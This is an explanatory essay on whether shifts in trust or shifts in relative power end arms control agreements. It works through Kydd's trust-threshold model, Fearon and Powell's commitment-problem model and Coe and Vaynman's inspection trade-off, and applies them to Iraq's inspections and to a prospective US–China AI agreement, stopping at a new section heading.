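# Beliefs, power and the survival of US–China AI cooperation

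## What counts as a shift in beliefs and what as a shift in power

Rival states sometimes agree to limit their weapons, and some of those agreements later collapse. Scholars of international relations explain the collapses in two main ways. Either leaders changed their minds about what the other side meant to do, or relative power shifted so far that terms which had suited both sides no longer suited one of them. The question now matters in practice for artificial intelligence (AI), because the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). If mistrust usually ends such agreements, inspections and reassurance can protect them. If shifts in power are the usual cause, the parties need terms they can revise, because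 even very good inspections will not preserve a deal that no longer suits one side.

### Arms control and its vocabulary

The most widely used definition of arms control comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the American strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. They start from the premise, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), that potential enemies share a military interest in avoiding a war that neither chose, keeping down the cost of their competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. Arms control in this sense is any restraint on weapons or military activity that potential enemies agree on, including limits on numbers, rules about where troops may be, and measures against accidental war. The political scientist Jane Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 such agreements since 1713, making them only somewhat more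 frequent than wars between states.

A channel for warning the other government about a dangerous AI system easily fits this definition of arms control because it is meant to prevent accidental war. A cap on civilian AI research fits less well, since it counts only to the extent that the two governments accept it for security reasons.

Monitoring means collecting information on what the other side does, with or without its consent, and verification means using that information to judge whether the other side is keeping an agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes a process in which monitoring systems gather data, analysts sort the data and compare sources, and political leaders then decide whether the result shows compliance. According to the paper, the last step is essentially political because treaty language can be vague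 and the analysis always leaves some doubt. Beliefs therefore affect verification, because a leader who already expects cheating will read an ambiguous satellite image differently from one who does not.

Much of the data comes from national technical means, the satellites, sensors and interception systems that a state operates without the other side's help. The United States and Russia would run these systems even without treaties, whereas on-site inspections exist only because a treaty provides for them. The superpowers never settled what the phrase "national technical means" covered. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, neither side pressed for a clear definition, although their agreements defined far more obscure items in meticulous detail.

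Monitoring that proves a state's compliance may also weaken that state, which is known as the transparency–security trade-off. For example, an inspector who confirms a missile count may also learn where the missiles are vulnerable. Vaynman cites George Shultz, then US Secretary of State, who told a planning meeting in February 1988 that Washington would have to weigh the intrusiveness of the inspections it demanded against the effect on its own security.

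Verification mainly guards against breakout, a secret or sudden departure from agreed limits meant to gain a lead before the other side can respond. The response window is the time available to act before that lead becomes decisive. No verification system catches everything. Podvig and Woolf (2019) explain in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* that from the 1970s the superpowers aimed only to detect militarily significant violations in time to offset them.

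Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time. A breakout from an AI agreement might be a secret training run on undeclared compute.

### The two shifts

A belief shift is a change in what leaders think another state intends, while that state's capabilities stay the same. Suppose a coup brings unknown officers to power in a country that has signed a missile treaty. The country has as many missiles as before, but its treaty partner raises its estimate of the risk of cheating from one in ten to one in two.

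A power shift is a change in what each side could gain or lose in open competition or conflict, while their intentions stay the same. Suppose the same government stays in office with the same aims, but its engineers learn to fit ten warheads on a missile that used to carry one. Its partner trusts it no less than before but now stands to lose far more in a war, and a limit on the number of missiles no longer provides the safety it once did.

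A shift in beliefs can be a gain in trust as well as a loss of it. In Vaynman's account, a government is most uncertain when it thinks its rival is equally likely to have strong or weak incentives to cheat, and it can reach that point from either trust or distrust. States that had taken each other's restraint for granted start to hedge and want a written agreement with some light reporting. States that had been sure of being cheated come to see an agreement as worth the risk, provided that the monitoring is intrusive. Both shifts make new agreements more likely, so the coup in the example above might produce a stricter treaty. An agreement is in danger when a government goes from doubting its rival to firmly expecting it to cheat.

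Some events are hard to classify as a shift in either beliefs or power alone. If inspectors find hidden missiles, the missiles add to what the cheater could do in a war and the concealment is evidence about its aims, so estimates of both change at the same time.

### The scholarship behind each explanation

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, did most to put perception at the centre of the subject. *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (Jervis 1976) argued that one state's attempts to become secure make other states feel insecure, and that they respond in kind. This spiral, known as the security dilemma, gets worse because decision makers form inflexible images of their own intentions and their opponents', so even states with fundamentally compatible goals can end up at war. But Jervis did not think that all conflict was misunderstanding, and a government also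 suffers if it mistakes an aggressor for a frightened neighbour. His *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* contrasts the outbreak of war in 1914, to which threats and insecurity may have led, with the British conciliation that ended in war in 1939.

In *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations*, Deborah Welch Larson (1997) applies the psychology of trust to negotiations. She argues that states with compatible preferences often fail to cooperate because policy-makers misjudge the opponent's motives and then dismiss its cooperative proposals. She proposes a series of small agreements in which each side can test the other's good faith without risking much.

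Andrew Kydd's 2005 book, quoted in Wheeler (2008), defines trust more exactly, as the belief that the other side would rather cooperate mutually than exploit one's own cooperation. Wheeler finds this definition too thin. He draws on the philosopher Martin Hollis, who argued that a true egoist can never pass up a profitable chance to exploit others, so real trust requires people who will sometimes forgo their own advantage. The objection has force as an account of what trust is, but Kydd's definition is more useful for studying agreements because it makes trust an estimate that evidence can raise or lower.

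Some practitioners doubt that trust matters much. The Israeli politician Ehud Barak, discussed in E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?*, held that the real question was whether some agreement could leave both sides better off. The scholars who stress power start from a similar position.

John Mearsheimer argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that a state can never be certain of another's intentions, so it has to prepare for what the other is able to do. Robert Powell's work on bargaining does not depend on hostile intentions. A state that will be stronger later cannot bind itself now to keep today's terms, and its rival knows this, which political scientists call a commitment problem. Power-transition theory, a related school, holds that war becomes more likely as rising states seek a larger share of what the strong already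 hold and the leading state tries to forestall them. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) links this theory to states' use of arms control to negotiate limits that preserve their own military advantage. A state that signed for that reason has a motive to leave once the advantage is gone, whatever it thinks of its partner.

Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) includes both explanations. It uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Jervis argued that cooperation becomes more likely when each side would lose little by being exploited and gain little by exploiting the other, and when both would gain a lot from cooperation and lose a lot from mutual hostility. It also becomes more likely when each side expects the other to cooperate. A power shift changes the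 gains and losses, while a belief shift changes what each side expects the other to do.

### Why the two are hard to separate

Outside a model, beliefs and power seldom shift separately. When a state's economy and armed forces grow, it gains new options. Its neighbours cannot observe its leaders' intentions, so they may mistake the new options for new aims. Power-transition theory implies that rising states actually do become more demanding. In that case, the power shift would still change the neighbours' beliefs, but their new beliefs would be accurate.

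Shifts in beliefs can also cause shifts in power. A government that distrusts its rival builds weapons as a precaution, and the rival responds by building its own. The two will rarely build at the same speed, so after some years one of them is ahead. Anyone who looked only at the final year might conclude that this power shift had ended the agreement, even though distrust came first and caused the shift. In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis gave this kind of change over time as part of the reason historians still dispute the origins of the First World War.

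Whether the end of the Cold War counts as a shift in beliefs or in power depends on how far back one traces the cause. Jervis credited its unprecedented progress in arms control to liberalization inside the Soviet Union more than to any shift in the balance of power. Yet Larson observes that the arms race and the global competition nearly bankrupted the United States and contributed to the Soviet collapse. If economic strain helped push Soviet leaders towards reform, then a loss of power helped cause the change of intentions that Jervis described. The two accounts can both be right about the events they cover.

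### Four tests

Four tests can still narrow the possibilities in a particular case. They work best in combination, because each has a known weakness.

The simplest test is to ask whether beliefs or power changed first. Most experts agree, according to Podvig and Woolf, that relations between Washington and Moscow improved before either changed its approach to the negotiations that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 1991 treaty on strategic arms. The treaties resulted from the political change. Speed is another clue, since political relations can turn from détente to confrontation almost overnight, as SIPRI noted. If an agreement fails within weeks while arsenals stay the same, a shift in beliefs is the more likely cause. The test's weakness is that leaders also act on the shifts in power they expect. A government that expects to be overtaken in five years may abandon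 a deal today, before any measure of power has changed.

Leaders' private statements are better evidence of their beliefs than their public ones. Larson points out that leaders often have domestic reasons to promote distrust of a foreign enemy, since it helps legitimize their rule or their foreign policy. Vaynman uses interviews with two of Ronald Reagan's officials to reconstruct a meeting in a Miami hotel room on 10 September 1987, where the president's advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate. The officials were recalling the meeting in 1990, three years later. For the Soviet side, she has memos from late 1986 about Reagan's political troubles but has to infer how Soviet leaders interpreted them. Private records are usually this uneven, and most of those from recent talks remain closed.

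A third test is whether new terms could have saved the deal. Larson defines a missed opportunity as a situation with at least one alternative that the parties preferred, or would have preferred, to no agreement. Distrust is the better explanation if one side refused revised limits because it assumed a trick, when those limits would have matched the new balance of power and left both sides better off. Beliefs were also the problem if extra inspections would have been enough to keep both sides in. The evidence points to power if no terms could have satisfied both sides, because one expected to do better without limits or could not promise to respect them once it grew stronger. The test depends on a counterfactual, so it is most reliable where negotiators proposed the alternative.

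Agreements that outlived a change in only one factor are also informative. If an agreement survives a large change in relative power while trust stays steady, that is evidence that power shifts alone are not enough to end agreements. Survival through a collapse of trust, with relative power unchanged, is similar evidence about beliefs. This test therefore requires studying agreements that lasted as well as those that failed. It can mislead when an agreement required very little. Podvig and Woolf observe that some Cold War treaties merely ratified choices about forces that both sides would probably have made anyway. The survival of such a treaty is weak evidence of what threatens more demanding ones.

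### Domestic politics and issue linkage

An agreement can also end when neither beliefs nor power has changed. A new government may drop a treaty because its voters or its party dislike it, and *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes an older argument that arms manufacturers and the military lobby for confrontation. Domestic politics is a rival explanation to shifts in beliefs or power when the upheaval happens inside the state that leaves. Upheaval inside the other state is a source of belief shifts because, in Vaynman's argument, it makes foreign observers less sure that the old policy will continue.

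Issue linkage means suspending one kind of cooperation to punish conduct in another field. A government might break off AI talks over a trade dispute, even though it still thinks its partner would have kept an AI agreement and that the agreement would be just as beneficial. The usual sign is that the complaint concerns something outside the agreement and nobody alleges a violation of it. But an invasion of a third country, for example, may also convince a government that its treaty partner is more aggressive than it had thought. Suspending cooperation may then look like punishment but reflect a belief shift. Often, only private records can show which of the two took place.

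## How each shift can end an agreement

Political scientists have a separate model for each explanation. In the belief model, a government doesn't know whether its partner is trustworthy, and it keeps an agreement only while it thinks this is likely enough. In the power model, an agreement can fail even though each side knows exactly what the other wants. Both models leave out a great deal, but researchers can use them to work out how large a shift must be to end cooperation and which remedies could help.

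### The trust threshold

Kydd set out the belief model in his 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. Two states each choose between restraint and arming. A state receives R if both show restraint, T if it arms while the other holds back, P if both arm, and S if it holds back while the other arms. A trustworthy state ranks R above T, while an untrustworthy state ranks T above R and so arms whatever it expects the other to do. Both types rank P above S, because neither wants to be the only one holding back.

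Each state knows its own type but not its partner's. Suppose that a trustworthy state puts the probability that its partner is also trustworthy at p, and that a trustworthy partner would hold back. On average, restraint then brings pR + (1 − p)S, and arming brings pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is at least as good when p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S). Solving for p gives the trust threshold:

p* = (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

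The term P − S is what a state loses by holding back when its partner arms, and R − T is what it loses by arming when its partner holds back. The threshold is high when the first loss is large and the second is small.

The table illustrates this with made-up payoffs. R is 4, T is 3 and P is 2 throughout, and S starts at 0.

| Situation | p | p* | Value of restraint | Value of arming | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
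| Starting point | 0.7 | 0.67 | 2.8 | 2.7 | Restraint |
| Trust falls | 0.6 | 0.67 | 2.4 | 2.6 | Arming |
| Power shifts, so that S = −2 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 2.2 | 2.7 | Arming |
| Trust falls, but monitoring lifts S to 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 3.0 | 2.6 | Restraint |

A belief shift changes p and leaves the threshold where it was, while a power shift, such as the partner's move to ten warheads on each missile, raises p*. Monitoring also works on p*. It need not make the partner any more honest, but early warning of a breakout makes misplaced trust less costly. (These payoffs leave out the transparency–security trade-off.)

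A shift in power can also make exploitation more rewarding. If T rises from 3 to 3.5 in the starting case, p* again rises to 0.80. Once T passes R, no amount of trust is enough, and the state has itself become untrustworthy in Kydd's sense. In this model, whether a state is trustworthy depends only on how it ranks the payoffs, so new weapons could make a state untrustworthy even if its leaders and their wider aims stayed the same.

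The threshold also assumes that a trustworthy partner will certainly hold back, but it will do so only if it trusts the other side. Suppose a state thinks there is a 0.7 chance that its partner is trustworthy, and a 0.9 chance that a trustworthy partner trusts it back. The chance that the partner holds back is then 0.63, below the threshold of 0.67. An agreement that both states would have kept can therefore end because one state is not sure enough that the other trusts it.

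Kydd's account leaves out punishment. In the older theory of cooperation, even states that would like to exploit each other may hold back because they expect cheating to lead to retaliation later. An agreement between two untrustworthy states could therefore survive if each was likely to catch the other cheating, so low trust alone does not prove that an agreement will fail.

### Costly signals

A government cannot raise its partner's p just by declaring good intentions, since an untrustworthy government would declare them too. Threats have the same weakness. In July 1914, Russian officials told German leaders that Russia would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the Germans expected some bluster whatever Russia intended.

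Behaviour changes beliefs when one type of state finds it harder than the other does. The central result of *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) is that states can reassure each other if trustworthy ones are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Suppose a trustworthy government would agree to a certain troop cut with probability 0.9, and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.3. A rival that starts at p = 0.6 and sees the cut should raise its estimate to 0.82, because (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.82. This would be enough to restore cooperation even if the power shift in the table had raised the threshold to 0.80. If both types were equally likely to make the cut, the estimate would stay at 0.6.

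By the same arithmetic, a satellite image that is only 1.6 times as likely to come from an untrustworthy state as from a trustworthy one lowers p from 0.7 to about 0.6, so fairly weak evidence can end an agreement when p is near the threshold.

The size of the risk also matters. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) restates Kydd's model as a two-round game in which the stakes of the first round can vary. A trustworthy player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other player, while an untrustworthy player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploitation. Either type gets 0 if neither cooperates and −1 if it cooperates alone.

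With those payoffs, suppose each player thinks there is only a 0.2 chance that the other is trustworthy. They would need a chance of 0.5 to cooperate in a single round, so neither would. An opening round can still reveal which players are trustworthy if its stakes are between 0.4 and about 0.67 of those in the final round. If the opening stakes are lower, an untrustworthy player gains by cooperating at first and cheating in the final round. If they are higher, even a trustworthy player won't risk cooperating.

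Some such range exists at every level of distrust, and Kydd concluded that two states that both want only security can always reassure each other in the end. But the range shrinks quickly as trust falls. When each player sees a 0.05 chance that the other is trustworthy, the opening stakes have to be between 0.10 and 0.11 of the final ones. No real negotiator could set the size of a troop cut that precisely. Offensive realists, the school of Mearsheimer, similarly argue that gestures small enough to be safe are usually unconvincing, because an aggressor would make them too, and that larger, convincing ones are too dangerous for anyone.

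Yoder and Haynes tested the model on people in a laboratory. Trustworthy players identified each other best when the opening stakes were intermediate, as Kydd's argument implies, but the effect was much smaller than the theory predicted. Even the most credible signals left players unsure, many pairs of trustworthy players still ended up competing, and low initial trust made cooperation much harder. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking makes little sense as a theory of rational states but may describe how people behave. Unlike governments, laboratory players have no intelligence services, so the experiment is better evidence of a general human tendency toward worst-case thinking than of how often such thinking causes treaties to fail.

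When trust is too low for any concession abroad, a government may signal its aims better through actions at home, because what it loses by them depends less on how the rival responds. In 1958 the Egyptian leader Gamal Abdel Nasser cracked down on his country's Communists. American officials, who had compared him to Hitler only months earlier, then began mending relations with him. Such actions work as signals only if a government's choices at home are linked to its aims abroad.

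### When a deal fails although nobody hides anything

The power model assumes that both sides know everything. James Fearon published the standard version in 1995, and Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that the same mechanism underlies several other kinds of conflict.

Two states divide a stream of benefits worth 1 in every period. Either can start an open conflict at any time, which settles the division permanently but has a one-off cost. One state is in decline. Let p now be the share it could expect to win by conflict today (p no longer means trust), and let q be the smaller share it could expect to win by conflict from the next period onwards. The discount factor δ is today's value of one unit received a period later, and c is the declining state's cost of conflict.

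Conflict today is worth p/(1 − δ) − c to the declining state. If it waits, the most its rival can give it in the current period is the whole benefit of 1. After that its rival will be stronger and will offer only enough to prevent conflict, which is worth q/(1 − δ) − c. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + δ[q/(1 − δ) − c]. Multiplying both values by 1 − δ and rearranging shows that the declining state prefers conflict today when

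p − δq > (1 − δ)[1 + c(1 − δ)]

If δ = 0.9, c = 1 and p = 0.6, for example, the right-hand side is 0.11. If the declining state's share will fall to 0.55, the left-hand side is 0.105 and the state can accept the decline. If its share will fall to 0.5, the left-hand side is 0.15 and no offer is good enough. The threshold is about 0.544, so a loss of less than six percentage points in a single period is enough to make peace impossible.

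Conflict today is worth 5 to the declining state. If its share will fall to 0.5, the future without conflict is worth only 3.6 to it today. Its rival would have to hand over 1.4 at once to make up the difference, but only 1 is available.

In principle, some terms would leave both states better off than conflict. If the declining state kept 0.55 of the benefits for ever, it would have 5.5, which is more than conflict offers. Its rival would have 4.5, which is more than the 4 it would get from conflict even after its rise, if its costs are the same. But once the rival has grown stronger, the declining state will settle for as little as 0.4 per period, and nothing compels the rival to keep giving it 0.55. The declining state can foresee this commitment problem, so it does not accept the promise.

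The declining state in this model fears the terms it will later have to accept peacefully, rather than an attack. Inspections would not reassure it, because its rival is hiding nothing.

Germany's position in July 1914 fits part of this description. German leaders thought that Russia's growing army would let it press harder in the Balkans and endanger Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but once it was stronger it would have had little reason to keep the promise, and Austria-Hungary could not have enforced it. Fear of decline made German leaders more willing to risk a war, but it was not enough on its own to cause one. At the start of the crisis, they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down.

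### Speed, lasting damage and the advantage of moving first

The speed of a shift matters as much as its size. In the illustration, conflict follows if the declining state's share falls from 0.6 to 0.5 in one period. If the share falls to 0.55 in one period and 0.5 in the next, the declining state can accept both steps. Its rival has to give it almost everything for two periods (0.95 and then 0.9) before reducing the amount to 0.4. Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one period by more than the surplus the two sides gain by avoiding conflict.

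Whether a shift in power leads to conflict also depends heavily on whether the damage from conflict is one-off or lasting. One-off damage deters patient states very little, because they weigh it against a permanent loss of position. Raising c from 1 to 4 in the illustration moves the dividing line only from 0.544 to about 0.511. Powell's version assumes instead that conflict destroys a fraction d of all future benefits. Very patient states then choose conflict when Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the fall in the declining side's chance of winning. The fall has to exceed about 11 percentage points if conflict destroys a tenth of future benefits, and about 43 points if it destroys three tenths. Rivals who expect lasting damage can therefore tolerate much larger shifts in power without choosing conflict.

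Powell traced the danger of surprise attack to the same mechanism. A state that bargains when it could have attacked gives its rival the chance to strike first, which amounts to a shift in power. If conflict destroys a tenth of future benefits, patient states cannot keep the peace when striking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 11 percentage points. A state that breaks out of an arms agreement can gain a similar head start. Monitoring would help even if all sides knew each other's aims, because early warning reduces the advantage of moving first.

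A related danger arises when two sides bargain over something that is itself a source of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Any concession weakens the state that makes it and invites further demands. Fearon found that this does not lead to war as long as small concessions cause only small changes in military strength. The weaker state concedes in stages, and at each stage is no worse off than if it had fought. War can follow when a single concession, such as a mountain pass, abruptly changes the military odds. For arms control, this suggests dividing large cuts into steps, none of which would leave either side suddenly exposed.

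The model also implies remedies other than inspection. A rising state may have good reason to limit its own growth, because a rival that expects to keep its position has no motive to fight now. An arms agreement can set such limits, if both sides can see that they hold. The rising state can also fill the gap in its early payments with outside money, such as the borrowing and foreign aid that Powell mentions in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*.

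### How far the power model applies

The breakdown condition depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that both sides agree on p, q and c, and that the shift in power is certain, permanent and outside their control. They cannot borrow, and no third party enforces the terms. It also assumes that conflict settles the division of benefits for good. A preventive war may come close to doing that, but withdrawing from a treaty usually does not, because the state that withdraws can return to talks a few years later and its rival can match whatever it builds in the meantime. The condition therefore fits an arms agreement best when one side could use withdrawal to gain a lead that the other could never close.

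Powell asks whether large enough shifts happen often. States choose how much to spend on their armed forces, so a government that suffers an economic shock can protect its military position by cutting other spending. If governments do this, large changes in wealth may produce only modest changes in power. He calls the emphasis on commitment problems a research bet and does not claim that theory has ruled out the alternatives. The evidence for the bet comes mainly from civil wars, a quarter of which last a decade or more. After a few years of fighting, each side knows the other's strength and resolve fairly well, so uncertainty poorly explains why the war continues.

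In Fearon's and Powell's models, the rising state always wants peace because it will be stronger later. But Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, count Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weaker, rising states that went to war. In their view, the standard models treat a state's growth as independent of what other states do. A rising state that expected a rival to obstruct its growth would have less reason to wait.

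The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to AI and argues that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligent AI. The argument depends on such an AI shifting power as suddenly and permanently as the model requires. If rivals could catch up within months, the case for attacking first would be much weaker.

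### Whether leaders learn as the belief model assumes

The belief model's own weak point is its assumption that leaders weigh evidence correctly. Larson found that distrustful policy-makers dismiss cooperative proposals. In the model's terms, they treat every proposal as equally likely to come from either type of state, so p never rises, however generous the proposal is.

Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) compares how leaders and intelligence services judge a rival's intentions. Yoder and Haynes cite it among the evidence that real decision makers are often far from rational. She finds that leaders relied heavily on vivid personal impressions, including those from meetings with their counterparts, while intelligence services paid most attention to military capabilities. If she is right, the same rival can look more trustworthy to a president and more dangerous to his analysts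 in the same year. That makes it hard to say what "the state" believed, and a historian who reads only the intelligence estimates may mistake a belief shift for a power shift.

Evidence of a rival's intentions can be informal. In March 1972, Richard Nixon wanted to know whether the Soviet delegation was serious about limiting strategic arms, and his chief negotiator reported that the Russians were working more normal hours and drinking less. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen, 2021) opens with this exchange and then examines nine Soviet attempts at reassurance during the Cold War. By Bowen's account, American policy-makers read five correctly and four wrongly. For example, they misread a troop reduction in 1956 but judged another correctly in 1960.

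Bowen argues that the size of the sacrifice alone cannot explain which signals Washington believed. American officials looked for signs that Soviet leaders were risking their own positions, for instance by acting against the interests of the military or other powerful groups. This usefully adds to Kydd's account, because a government can often pass the losses from a failed gesture on to its population while its leaders lose nothing. However, Bowen chose the nine cases to test his theory, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often governments judge each other correctly.

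*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) surveys models in which one side's misperception can trap both sides in conflict if the other side does not know about it. If both sides know about the misperception, it eventually gives way to cooperation. In models where each side remembers only recent events, conflict comes and goes in cycles. This is an argument for treaty commissions in which a government can raise a suspicious observation before acting on it.

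Kydd's model is hard to test against the historical record because the game has several possible outcomes for the same payoffs, and with suitable assumptions about beliefs it can fit almost any sequence of events. In his book, Kydd concludes that hostile spirals between two states that only want security can happen, but are much less likely than spirals in which at least one side has aggressive aims. If so, a state that loses trust in the other is often right to do so, and reassurance would not have saved the agreement in those cases.

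Britain's approach to Germany in the late 1930s is an example of accurate distrust. Britain made a series of concessions while it was unsure of Hitler's aims, but after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia it became increasingly certain that nothing it could accept would satisfy him. Shortly before the war, Foreign Secretary Lord Halifax wrote that he did not "see any way of accommodating him". Powell uses the case against theories that attribute war to uncertainty, since this war came as uncertainty lessened. In Kydd's terms, war came because p had fallen close to zero.

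### When beliefs and power move together

Charles Glaser's *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010) treats the two explanations as parts of a single decision. Glaser argues that a state's best choice depends on its own motives, its information about the other side's motives, and its material situation, which includes relative power and whether attack or defence has the advantage. The formula for the trust threshold includes all three. Motives determine whether R exceeds T, p reflects the state's information, and P − S depends largely on the material situation.

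On Glaser's view, the end of an agreement may have no single cause. In the table's starting case, p is 0.7 and the threshold is 0.67. If p slips to 0.68, the agreement holds. It also holds if p stays at 0.7 while a small power shift lowers S from 0 to −0.2, which raises the threshold to about 0.69. If both happen, p is below the threshold and the agreement ends. Neither shift would have ended it alone, so there is no sensible way to pick one as the cause. Historical cases near the threshold may often be like this.

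A suspected weapons programme is even harder to classify as a shift in power or a shift in beliefs, because the rival's power may not have changed at all. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military programmes that states choose to start, rather than from economic growth. If others can see such a programme, the threat of a preventive attack deters it. If they cannot, a state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as a fait accompli, and its rival may attack without conclusive evidence.

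Under the power model's assumptions, even weak evidence of secret arming might be enough to end an agreement. Suppose the worried state could expect a share of 0.6 from conflict today, and its share will fall to 0.4 if the rival is secretly arming but stay at 0.6 if it is not. With the same discount factor and cost as before, conflict today becomes the better choice once the probability of a secret programme exceeds about 0.28, when the rival is still probably not arming. Above that threshold, even giving the worried state the whole benefit of the current period would not save the agreement.

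An innocent rival can lower the suspicion by opening its sites to monitoring. However, in the model in Bas and Coe's *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), one state watches another's nuclear programme imperfectly and attacks only when success seems imminent, so a chance run of misleading observations can lead to a mistaken war. They also find that better monitoring can encourage proliferation. One likely reason is that a state confident of timely warning can wait, which makes the early stages of a programme safer for the state that starts it. Bas and Coe report that a programme's actual progress and intelligence estimates of that progress together explain most dealings between would-be nuclear states and their potential attackers. Debs and Monteiro use the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 to illustrate how a government may act on a wrong estimate.

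## Weapons inspections in Iraq, 1991 to 2003

United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from 1991 to 1998, and again for a few months from November 2002. Iraq had secretly destroyed its weapons in 1991, but the United States did not believe this and invaded in March 2003. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the inspections could not succeed because they made the Iraqi government easier to overthrow. Their explanation differs from the more obvious one, that the arrangement failed for lack of trust.

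### Why distrust is not enough

Coe and Vaynman start from the fact that a state can prove it is not arming by letting the other side inspect. Weapons factories are easier to observe than leaders' intentions. With enough access to catch any cheating at once, a state could respond immediately, and its partner's trustworthiness would not matter. Misplaced trust would then cause no loss, so the trust threshold p* would fall to zero. Distrust alone therefore cannot explain why arms control is rare, because suspicious states could agree on more inspections.

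States often refuse inspections because of the transparency–security trade-off, the risk that inspectors also learn how to weaken the state they are checking. A deal therefore needs monitoring that reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal.

### A deal without inspections

In the model, two states divide benefits worth 1 in every period, as in Powell's. One of them could arm, and the other watches for signs of it. The monitoring state can make an offer or start a costly conflict, which may mean war, sanctions, covert action or an arms race. Under a deal it makes more generous offers in return for restraint and withdraws them if it catches the other side cheating. A deal without inspections is possible if and only if

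δ[λ + τc(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[Wn − Vp]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | Today's value of one unit received a period later |
| λ | The chance that one period of secret investment produces the new weapons |
| τc | The chance that the monitoring state detects an investment using only its own intelligence |
| k | The cost of one period of investment |
| Wn | What conflict would be worth to the arming state once it had the new weapons |
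| Vp | What the arming state gets if the other side catches and punishes it |
| S | The surplus from the deal: the total benefits, 1/(1 − δ), minus what both states would get under punishment |

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the discounted gain from having the weapons rather than being punished, multiplied by the chance of getting them, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the most that a cheater can expect to lose, which is the whole discounted surplus multiplied by the chance that the other side discovers the cheating, either because the weapons appear or because it detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The deal is possible if the expected loss is at least as large as the temptation.

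A state needs better intelligence the faster its rival could arm and the more the weapons would change a conflict. A limit of a hundred nuclear warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden warheads matter less when the other side already has a hundred. Large warships suit arms deals monitored by intelligence because spies can see them under construction. Coe and Vaynman explain the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s this way.

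### When inspections make a deal impossible

Inspections raise the chance of detection from τc to τo. The first condition for a deal with inspections is the same as before, with τo in place of τc:

δ[λ + τo(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[Wn − Vp]

Vp and S may change too, because the monitoring state could now punish cheating by attacking a rival whose secrets it knows. The second condition covers safety:

1 + δWo − k + δ[λWn + (1 − λ)Vc] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

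Wo is the value of conflict to the monitoring state when it can use what its inspectors have learned. Vc is what the arming state gets if it shuts the inspectors out, the deal collapses and its first attempt to arm fails. The 1 is the current period's benefits, which the two states have already divided. The left-hand side adds these benefits to the most that each state could expect from breaking the deal. If the sum exceeds all the benefits available, no division can keep both states in the deal.

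The two conditions can conflict. In a made-up example, δ is 0.9, λ and k are both 0.1, and Wn is 5. Before any arming or inspection, conflict is worth 2 to the arming state and 7.5 to its rival, and they will fight if there is no deal. The total is 10, which leaves S at 0.5. If intelligence alone detects cheating with probability 0.1, a cheater expects to lose about 0.09 and gain 0.17, so no deal is possible. A deal would require a detection probability of about 0.31.

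Inspectors could achieve that, but suppose that each time they raise the chance of detection by ten percentage points, they also shift some of the value of conflict from the inspected state to the inspecting state.

| Value transferred per ten points | Least detection that deters cheating | Most detection that is safe | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | No limit | Yes |
| 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.72 | Yes |
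| 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.26 | No |

In the last row, both states would gain from a deal, but no level of openness would deter cheating without also tempting the inspecting state to attack.

The first row illustrates Coe and Vaynman's most surprising result. If inspections reveal nothing of military use, a deal is possible no matter how tempting the weapons are. With perfect monitoring, a state that faced a cheater would be no worse off than if it had never made the deal. The result assumes that both states know all the values in the model and that monitoring can come close to certainty, conditions that real governments would struggle to meet.

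The model also shows why refusing inspectors is poor evidence of guilt. Without a deal, the arming state's rival already knows that it is arming, but the state still keeps its sites closed because opening them would only weaken it in a conflict.

The severity of the trade-off depends largely on which other secrets lie near what inspectors need to check. Plants that produce nuclear material are few, large and slow, whereas a state could quickly assemble the material into weapons at many military bases. Coe and Vaynman note that the nuclear deal with Iran provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives. Data centres that train AI models raise the same problem because they also hold other secrets.

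### Secret disarmament, 1991 to 1995

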